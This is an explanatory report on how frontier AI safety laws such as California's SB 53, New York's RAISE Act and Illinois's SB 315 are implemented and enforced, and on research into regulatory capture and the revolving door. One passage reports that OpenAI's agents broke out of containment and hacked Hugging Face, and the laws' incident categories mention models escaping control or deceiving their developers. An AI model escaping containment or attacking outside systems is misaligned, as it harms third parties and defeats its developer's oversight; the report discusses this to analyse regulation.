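# How frontier AI safety rules can be captured, weakened or misapplied by the agencies that enforce them

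## How a frontier AI law gets from text to enforcement

A frontier AI law places safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models. California passed the first such law in the United States in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with statutes that repeat much of its wording. The European Union had already covered these models in its AI Act of 2024. The practical effect of these laws depends largely on agency staff who explain what a phrase requires, prosecutors who pick their cases, auditors, and judges, none of whom had a vote on the laws. Their choices can make a rule much weaker than its text suggests or harsher than the danger justifies.

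California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is the oldest of the three state laws and the model for the other two. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

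Large developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes control.

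### The stages of implementation

Implementation means everything between a law's passage and its effect. Its stages overlap, and officials sometimes return to an earlier one. Different people make the decisions at each stage, and each stage can weaken the law in a different way.

Legislators first decide how much there will be to enforce. If they narrow a bill's scope, no agency can widen it again. Some parts of SB 53 are rules, which fix in advance what a company must do. For example, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Other parts are standards, such as "materially increased catastrophic risk", which leave the judgment for later.

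A case from 2026 illustrates the point. After OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California said that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that causes death or injury
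- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

A break-in that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage will usually qualify as a reportable incident only under the clause on deception. The bill originally covered more, but an amendment limited some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. So the state may have read its law correctly and had no grounds to demand a report. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the choice of a narrow law over SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed.

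Agencies can then turn broad words into detailed requirements, through regulations that bind companies or guidance that does not. How far they can go depends on the statute. New York's legislature let an office in the state's Department of Financial Services adopt rules "as needed" and consider extra reporting requirements. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, has no comparably broad power, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The California office may adopt regulations only on which federal reporting schemes can stand in for the state's own. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General revise key definitions by rule. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the final version instead has the Department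 of Technology recommend changes for the legislature to make.

Without agency regulations, a vague phrase in the law stays vague until somebody litigates it, and companies follow their own lawyers' reading in the meantime. Regulations let officials keep up with the technology, but they also give companies a second chance to argue for a lenient reading, and an agency in a hurry can add paperwork that doesn't reduce risk.

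Developers then write their own safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal use of models. New York's version requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same ten. Neither law sets an acceptable level of risk. Both penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives developers a reason to promise little, since a demanding framework is easier to breach than a vague one. A developer may also change its framework, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

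Smaller choices also matter, such as who sets the reporting schedule. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California lets a company set a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the office has to agree to one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies to consider whether to seek an agreement for fewer summaries.

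There are good reasons for some of this delegation. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that a government that acts too early may entrench policies that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. On their account, SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, so that later policy can be better informed. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey also defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. This approach depends on somebody checking what the companies disclose.

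During monitoring, regulators can lose track of what the companies they oversee are doing. SB 53 directs the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but gives it no new power to inspect a company or demand test results. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though from January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents, anonymized and in aggregate. There are good reasons to keep security flaws and trade secrets confidential, but confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders who see no enforcement to tell whether companies are complying or officials are missing breaches. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations, so the Attorney General can learn of breaches from them as well.

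Once officials suspect a breach, they have to decide how to respond. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. The group said the company had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, so the group cannot sue under the penalty clause itself. The Attorney General would also have to decide how many violations to count, because SB 53 allows up to $1 million "per violation" without defining whether a report that omits four required summaries is one violation or four. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but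 faces no penalty under that clause.

Judges make the last decision in enforcement. An SB 53 penalty requires a lawsuit, so if the company contests the state's reading of the law, the state has to persuade a court. Judges can interpret a phrase narrowly, reduce a penalty, or rule that federal law overrides the state's (preemption). They can also stop an agency that has exceeded its powers, so a government loss is sometimes the right outcome. If a case settles, the court doesn't rule on what the law means, so other companies still have to guess.

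### Discretion, proportion and capture

Discretion is the freedom a law gives officials to decide what the law requires, whom to check and how to respond to a breach. Every stage after the statute involves some discretion. To remove it, legislators would have to write every requirement in advance, even though nobody can list what AI will be able to do next.

One test of how well officials use that discretion is whether they apply the law proportionately, matching the burden of a demand or penalty to the size and likelihood of the harm it prevents. SB 53 partly reflects this principle by tying the amount of a penalty to the severity of the violation. Under-enforcement means applying a rule less strictly than the risk warrants. An example would be the state doing nothing after a company releases a model able to break into computer networks and skips the safety assessment it promised in its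 framework. Over-enforcement means applying a rule more strictly than the risk warrants, such as seeking the full million dollars from a company that files a routine summary a week late, with no effect on anyone's safety.

Both definitions are based on the risk rather than the statute's text, so an official can follow a statute to the letter and still under-enforce it, as may have happened with the Hugging Face hack. People who disagree about how large the risk is will also disagree about enforcement. The same enforcement will seem lax to someone who thinks catastrophic accidents are likely and restrained to someone who doubts it, and a closer reading of the statute will not settle their disagreement.

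Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that was caused by industry influence on policymakers or regulators. Someone who alleges it has to show that the outcome was bad, that industry had influence, and that the influence caused the outcome. A meeting between a company and its regulator is not enough, and neither is a decision that the company likes. For example, amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Developers had an obvious interest in the cut, but that does not show that they caused it or that the higher penalty would have served the public better. Because the definition includes influence on policymakers, capture can happen in the legislature, before an agency acts.

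### Four causes of a weak outcome

If the Midas Project's allegation is correct and California never brings a case, there could be several quite different explanations.

OpenAI might have persuaded officials to look away at the public's expense, which would be capture. The Attorney General's office might instead have lacked capacity, with nobody who could judge whether a published document amounts to a proper assessment of loss of control and no money to hire such a person. The office might have had the staff, studied the framework carefully and concluded in good faith that the company had kept its promise, which on our supposition would be an honest misjudgment. Finally, the cause might have been political direction, either because a political superior told the office to leave AI companies alone or because an official held back when a superior wanted it.

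Capture, lack of capacity, misjudgment and political direction all look the same from outside, because in each case a complaint leads to no lawsuit. Their remedies differ, and some conflict. Against capture, reformers usually propose disclosure of lobbying contacts, limits on moving between agency and industry, and funding that companies cannot threaten. An agency that lacks capacity needs money, technical staff and rights to information. The remedy for misjudgment is better evidence and a review of past decisions. The remedy for political direction is legal independence, or at least written reasons that a court can examine.

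The wrong remedy can make an agency's problem worse. Giving a captured agency a larger budget may lead to more of the decisions that industry wants. If an agency simply lacks expertise, a strict ban on hiring from AI companies shuts out many of the few people who have it. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists among its contributors one person who now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another who now works at Anthropic, as well as an adviser who has since joined OpenAI. These moves aren't evidence of capture, but they suggest why a rule against capture can reduce an agency's capacity.

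The causes can also combine. Companies might lobby for a small budget, for example, which would make the resulting staff shortage a symptom of capture. Still, each cause tends to leave different evidence. An understaffed agency will miss deadlines in all its work, including cases where industry has no stake. Honest errors should favor companies in some cases and hurt them in others, and officials should correct some of them when new facts arrive. Political direction may leave a written order. President Trump's executive order on a national AI policy framework, for example, directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge to impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Capture is the hardest to establish because it requires some evidence of what officials would have done without the influence.

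The same causes can also produce excessive enforcement. An established company may press for requirements that a smaller rival cannot afford. Staff who do not understand a model may demand every document about it, and a government may single out a firm it dislikes. Political direction does not always weaken enforcement, however. Newsom ordered state agencies to fast-track two newly signed laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Whether such an order improves enforcement depends on what the agencies do while rushing.

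### The main laws and proposals

As of early December 2026, companies face binding duties under California's SB 53 and the EU's law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, begins to apply on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk, but gives companies 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also makes large developers pay for the office that oversees them.

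Part of Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require the audits or safety frameworks until January 1, 2028, so for another year a company cannot violate Illinois law by breaking its framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national compliance standard in practice, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, also finds signs of a consensus around published safety frameworks, and includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts in that consensus.

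The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The European Commission enforces the Act's chapter on general-purpose models through its AI Office. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet its duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines has to show compliance some other way. The Commission can fine a company directly, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. The maximum fine for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California for a company of any size.

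The United States has no comparable federal statute. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a review of frontier models that is voluntary for developers. Executive orders direct federal agencies, and a president can withdraw them without congressional approval.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace that arrangement with binding law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce who would write the rules. The largest developers would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. Penalties would accrue daily, so a single violation lasting a month could cost $30 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary determination would allow a 45-day suspension, and a written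 finding would allow a 90-day suspension, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could request an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer and maximum penalty | When powers begin | What officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53; text in AGORA | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework; report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days | Attorney General; $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 | Severity of a breach; whether to sue; which federal reporting schemes can substitute |
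| New York RAISE Act; text from New York State Senate | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation. The oversight office can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | January 1, 2027 | Rules "as needed"; extra reporting; schedule for risk summaries |
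| Illinois SB 315; text from Illinois General Assembly | Same thresholds | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation. The emergency management agency can fine $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits January 1, 2028 | Fees; content of disclosure statements; which federal schemes can substitute |
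| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; for systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation, security and incident reports | European Commission; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2, 2025; enforcement August 2, 2026 | Which other models pose systemic risk; whether measures outside the Code suffice; size of a fine |
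| US executive order | Developers that volunteer | None binding | No penalty for staying out | Order dated June 2, 2026 | How reviews work and whether they continue |
| FRONTIER Act (bill); summary from Rep. Trahan's office | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports; for higher tiers, framework, yearly audit and then an IVO | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in; $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not law | Minimum content of frameworks; licensing of IVOs; higher thresholds; emergency orders |

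California may soon change SB 53. On November 18, 2026, the state published recommendations that would replace much of the law's reliance on company-written frameworks with state-set baseline standards. The recommendations also include mandatory independent testing, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Each of these proposals would give officials far more discretion than they have now, and more room to err by being too strict or too lenient.

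The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, by contrast, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets. All three have already been enacted, so the clause's effect on them would depend partly on what counts as "new".

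## How industry influence captures a regulator, and how often it does

Scholars have studied capture since the 1950s, mostly in older fields such as railroads, banking, patents and air pollution. They have described several ways companies can get a regulator to serve their interests, only some of which involve anything like a bribe. Researchers began measuring capture later, and their results are harder to interpret. They have found industry influence in many places but have rarely been able to show that it left the public worse off.

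### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

The best-known theory comes from the economist George Stigler (1971), who analyzed regulation in terms of supply and demand. A government can forbid, compel, tax and subsidize, so it can make an industry richer, for example by keeping out new competitors. Firms therefore seek regulation that suits them, and the political process lets fairly small groups obtain it. Stigler thought that, as a rule, regulation was "acquired by the industry" and worked mainly for the industry's benefit (reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Quote of the Day*, 2018), though he accepted that governments sometimes impose it on an unwilling industry.

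A few firms can outweigh millions of voters. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, writing about Stigler's theory, points out that voters have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, so they seldom reward politicians who help them or punish those who don't. A small industry can also organize more easily than a large public.

Pierce (2015), in *The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research*, describes a hypothetical air quality rule that would bring $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and cost ten firms $1 billion. The benefits are three times the costs, so the agency should issue the rule. But each member of the public has only $10 at stake, too little to justify an evening of reading about emission limits. Each firm has $100 million at stake, so it can spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants and still save $90 million if the agency drops the rule. Officials then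 hear a detailed case against the rule and almost nothing in its favor.

Stigler's theory predicts too much capture. If small groups with large stakes always won, it would be hard to explain how the United States got clean air rules or safer food. Stigler also made little distinction between the legislators who pass a law and the officials who apply it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that his classic examples, limits on truck weights and occupational licensing, were mostly the work of state legislatures. To explain how a firm captures an agency after a legislature has passed a sound law, we need a model in which the agency can do something the legislature cannot see.

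### When an agency can hide what it knows

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) models how a firm can capture its regulator. Congress wants good regulation but cannot observe the firm directly, so it relies on an agency. The agency sometimes discovers a fact that would cost the firm money, such as evidence that the firm's costs are lower than it claims. The agency can report the fact or pretend it found nothing. The firm would like to pay for silence. Congress anticipates this and designs the system to make silence unattractive to the agency.

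Suppose an official's silence about a damaging fact is worth $1 million to a firm. Handing over cash is illegal and risky, so the firm has to use an indirect favor, such as a job some years later. Suppose this costs the firm $2 for every $1 of benefit that reaches the official. The most the firm can offer without losing money is a favor worth $500,000 to the official. If an honest report would bring the official a promotion and a better reputation worth $400,000 in total, the official gains more by staying silent, so the fact stays hidden.

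Congress could reduce what the firm gains from the official's silence. If that gain were only $700,000, the firm would offer at most $350,000, and the official would do better to report. Congress could instead make favors more expensive to deliver, perhaps by restricting the jobs that former officials may take. If the firm had to spend $3 to give the official $1 of benefit, it would offer at most about $333,000 with the original gain, which is also too little. Or Congress could raise the reward for disclosure above $500,000. In general, the official reports if the reward exceeds G ÷ c, where G is the firm's gain from silence and c is the number of dollars it spends to give the official $1 of benefit.

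All of these responses have drawbacks. Laffont and Tirole focus mainly on lowering the stake, and they show that the danger of capture pushes governments toward "low-powered" incentive schemes, in which a firm keeps little of the money it saves by cutting costs. This gives the firm less reason to hide that its costs are low, but also less reason to reduce them.

In the working-paper version of *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole also reject the idea that regulation simply goes to whichever group would pay the most for it. According to the paper's abstract, an industry's power depends on how much more it knows than Congress does, and a group has more power when it wants inefficient regulation than when it wants efficient regulation. Frontier AI developers would therefore seem to have a lot of power, since they know far more about their models than any legislature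 does. By the same logic, California's protection for employees who report violations should help, because buying an official's silence is worth less if an engineer may reveal the same fact.

The model assumes that the legislature wants to prevent capture, which won't be true if the industry has already won over the legislators. It also focuses on favors. Carpenter and Moss mention other models in which officials want to serve the public but fear political or legal retaliation. Making favors more expensive doesn't prevent threats, and a firm whose threat succeeds avoids the expense of carrying it out.

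### Overload and shared assumptions

A firm can also influence an agency by overloading it with information, which Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls information capture. American law does not limit how much material people may send to an agency that is writing a rule. Courts may strike the rule down if the agency fails to answer a well-supported criticism, as Pierce explains, so each technical objection creates work for officials and a possible ground for a lawsuit. A company with a large legal budget therefore has good reason to submit as much detail as it can. Groups with less money cannot keep up with the argument, and eventually only insiders can follow it.

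Judges developed some of these doctrines to bring agency decisions into the open, but Wagner argues that they have had the opposite effect. Her account also points to a limit of the remedy that Laffont and Tirole's model suggests, which is to force firms to disclose information. Disclosure helps an agency that lacks information, but an agency that already has more documents than it can review needs somebody to filter them.

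Officials may also come to think like the industry without receiving favors or threats or being swamped with paperwork. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic account, in which unequal stakes let some interests beat others, with this slower "colonization of ideas". In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, James Kwak calls it cultural capture. Regulators spend their working lives with people from the industry, pick up their vocabulary and assumptions, and in time can hardly imagine another way of approaching a problem, perhaps without noticing the change.

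The idea of regulatory capture dates back to at least 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US Attorney General, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that the letter is only a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter, not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

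The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, may be a modern example. An article in ProMarket traced the careers of the SEC's enforcement lawyers. None of the lawyers it identified as working there in 2015 left to do traditional work for shareholders who sue companies, and none of the enforcement division's upper or middle managers in January 2020 had come from that side of the profession. Enforcement lawyers might therefore absorb one side's view of what a reasonable case looks like because they never work with the other side. This is a conjecture, since a career path doesn't show what someone thinks.

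### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too readily. They compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before the father's murder. The quarrel gives detectives a reason to investigate the son, but it isn't enough for a jury to convict him.

Their own test has three parts. Whoever alleges capture must first say what the public interest required, specifically enough that someone else could show the claim is wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from the public interest and toward the industry's. Finally, they must show that the industry deliberately worked for this shift and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

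The last requirement is the most demanding. Carpenter and Moss include it because an industry can benefit from a rule by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a side effect of a rule that serves the public well. Stigler had recommended inferring a policy's true purpose from who gained by it, but almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so this method will almost always find someone to suspect. For example, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a US limit on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support for the limit would explain the firms' silence equally well.

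Hardly any case passes the test in full. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the American airline business until Congress abolished it, may come closest, but even there Carpenter and Moss consider deliberate industry action hard to prove. They admit that such a strict test will miss some real cases, so a claim that fails it is unproven but not necessarily false. In a debate reported by The Regulatory Review, the law professor Sidney Shapiro was more willing to infer capture from a pattern of agency decisions that follow what regulated firms propose. The requirement of intent also suits cultural capture poorly, because officials can gradually adopt the industry's outlook without anyone planning it.

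For the first part of the test, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the statute can serve as a measure of the public interest, so that capture means advancing the industry's interests over what the legislature intended. This gives courts and critics a definite standard to argue about. But if lobbyists have already weakened the statute, an agency that applies it faithfully will not appear captured.

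Firms can use capture to obtain regulation or to weaken it. In Stigler's cases, established firms obtained regulation that kept rivals out. Carpenter and Moss contrast this with "corrosive" capture, in which firms get officials to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Their examples of how rules erode include rulings by two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s that freed national banks and federal savings institutions from state mortgage laws. Repealing a rule may be a sensible response if incumbents use it to block competitors, but it gives the industry what it wanted if the aim was to escape the rule.

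Nobody has a reliable count of captured agencies. Carpenter and Moss suspect that capture is common in a weak form, in which industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation. When capture is strong, the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. The case studies in their book, which cover agencies including the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Transportation, found capture far from complete in each case.

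### Whom agencies hear when they write rules

Much of the quantitative evidence comes from a procedure called notice and comment. A US federal agency that wants to issue a binding rule must publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 60 days, and explain how it considered them. Because the comments and rules are public, researchers can compare the changes people requested with the final rules.

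Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, while other commenters did not. Business influence grew as the share of comments from business rose. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, looked at more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office reviewed. Rules were more likely to change during that review if only business groups lobbied, but not if only public interest groups did.

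Industry can dominate meetings with an agency before the public sees a proposed rule. Pierce reports figures from research by Wendy Wagner and colleagues on 90 rules in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited toxic air pollution. Agency officials had an average of 178 meetings with interested parties before publishing each proposal, and regulated firms had 170 times as many as the people whom the rules would protect. In more than half of the 90 cases, nobody from the protected side met officials. Similarly, financial institutions and their representatives accounted for 93.1% of about 450 early meetings on the Volcker Rule, which stopped banks from making certain speculative investments after the 2008 financial crisis.

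Courts may void a final rule that differs too much from the proposal, so agencies settle the main questions before publishing the proposal. That stage takes about twice as long as the one after publication.

The EPA's changes to the 90 rules may have favored industry mainly because of who commented. Of the changes the agency made in response to comments, 83% weakened the rules. But regulated firms had written 81% of the detailed comments, while advocates of stricter limits had submitted only 4% of all comments. An agency that gave every detailed comment the same chance of success would have produced roughly the same result.

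Research by the free-market Mercatus Center fits this reading. It found that agencies rejected 65% of comments that asked for stricter regulation and 59% of those that asked for looser regulation, a fairly small difference. That conflicts with Yackee and Yackee's finding that only business has influence, though the studies may measure different things. Counting accepted requests also gives a small correction the same weight as a billion-dollar concession, and it doesn't distinguish persuasion from capture. An official who changes a rule because a factory owner proved that a required filter doesn't work has done the job properly.

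Officials try to correct for self-interest by listening to groups with no money at stake. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when companies fund those groups. It matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016, covering 892 large companies and 11,002 nonprofits, to tax records of gifts from corporate foundations. Because some companies and nonprofits have similar interests anyway, the study compared each pair's comments in years with a recent donation to the same pair's comments in years without one.

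Nonprofits that had received a donation from a company in the preceding year were 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as that company. Their comments were also closer in wording than usual in the year after a gift. When a recent grantee had commented alongside its donor, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer in wording to the donor's comment and more likely to cite the company by name. On the most significant rules, agencies received three comments from financially connected nonprofits for every five from companies.

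The innocent explanation is that companies fund groups that already agree with them when a particular rule comes up, but it is also possible that the nonprofits sell their opinions. Bertrand and colleagues cannot rule out the innocent explanation, but they doubt that companies could time their gifts so precisely. They also argue that the public may lose either way, because an official who doesn't know about the money will mistake a subsidized comment for independent support. Monsanto seems to have understood this. In a leaked email about groups that the company funded to defend its weedkiller Roundup, an executive wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background".

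This evidence comes closer than most to showing deliberate action by industry, but it doesn't show that the final rules were worse. An agency can also repeat a company's language while rejecting its request.

### What a future job does to an official

People often leave agencies for the industries they regulated, a pattern known as the revolving door. An official who hopes for such a job may go easy on future employers. But employers may prefer somebody who has shown skill and toughness, in which case the same ambition would make enforcement stricter. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

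The clearest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked just over a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Nearly all of these were law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. The office assigns applications within each specialty more or less at random, so examiners could not have produced this difference by picking easy cases.

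Tabakovic and Wollmann tested whether examiners simply liked certain firms, which could explain why they both approved those firms' patents and went to work there. Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to find work. They favored firms near their old universities too, but only if they later left the agency. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Other inventors cited the patents that went to an examiner's future employer 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners were letting weaker inventions through.

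This is strong evidence that officials' hopes of a job can distort their decisions. It does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test, however, because it does not show that the law firms intended to trade jobs for leniency. Tabakovic and Wollmann acknowledge that a tacit understanding or even a social norm would produce the same pattern in the data.

At the SEC, however, lawyers who later joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting from 1990 to 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive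 personally. Lawyers who went to a firm at the 75th percentile for SEC defense work had won 28% more in damages than those who went to a firm with a typical amount of it. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings, and they were 7.4% more likely to have charged the chief executive.

There were also some signs of favoritism. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who worked in Washington and later joined the specialist firms, and among those whose new firms employed many former SEC staff. A larger gap in the evidence is that deHaan and colleagues could only study cases the SEC had decided to bring. If a lawyer did a future employer a favor by dropping an investigation, the case would not appear in their data.

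Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, gathered about 35,000 online résumés of current and former bank regulators and compared their job changes with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues suggest that banks pay for knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when agencies are enforcing them hard. They call their evidence "admittedly naïve", since we cannot tell from statewide totals whether an individual examiner was lenient with a particular bank.

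Under their explanation, the revolving door could produce excessive demands on companies rather than weak ones. If expertise in complicated regulation earns officials a better salary later, they have a reason to make regulation more complicated than it needs to be.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, while deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers with one another. A lawyer could be tougher than average overall and still go easy on one favored firm. The jobs also differ. A junior patent examiner makes many decisions that supervisors barely check, and the law firm on the other side knows who made each one. An SEC lawyer's work in court is public, so winning a large penalty advertises the lawyer's skill to potential employers.

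Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on departures from the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reported that scholars reach different conclusions depending on which agency they study. So findings about the patent office or the SEC can't safely be applied to an AI regulator, whose staff might do routine paperwork, bring public lawsuits or both.

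### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Cooling-off periods, which restrict former officials for a period after they leave, are the usual answer to the revolving door. The best support for them comes from SEC comment letters, in which staff question companies about their financial filings. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies that used former SEC lawyers to respond had about 32% lower odds of having to amend the filing than companies that used other lawyers. The effect came from lawyers who had recently left the agency, which suggests that they benefited from knowing their old colleagues. A temporary ban on contact should weaken that advantage, although recent leavers may also just have fresher knowledge of how the agency works.

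Such bans can leave former officials free to advise their new employers behind the scenes. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of enforcement at the SEC, joined a large law firm, a one-year rule barred him from appearing before the agency for the firm's clients. He could still advise his new colleagues, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* pointed out.

A ban on contact also doesn't prevent officials from granting favors before they leave, which is the problem at the patent office. A ban on taking the job would address that, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against reading their results as support for one. Such a ban could deter talented people from joining the agency and might remove a reason for examiners to work hard. Agencies already struggle to keep staff. Among bank regulators, 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with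 64% of those who started two decades later. Lucca and his co-authors caution that limiting moves between regulators and banks may make the problem worse, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The evidence therefore favors short bans on contact over long bans on employment, which would most hurt an agency that needs rare technical skills.

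Disclosure has a different kind of support, which is that it makes influence easier to trace. Researchers could count the meetings on the Volcker Rule and the EPA's pollution limits only because records of them existed. Corporate charitable gifts are much harder to follow. Chicago Booth Review reports that Bertrand and her co-authors call such grants "virtually undetectable" for citizens and officials without detailed data. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may have political motives, which would be two and a half times what companies give through political action committees.

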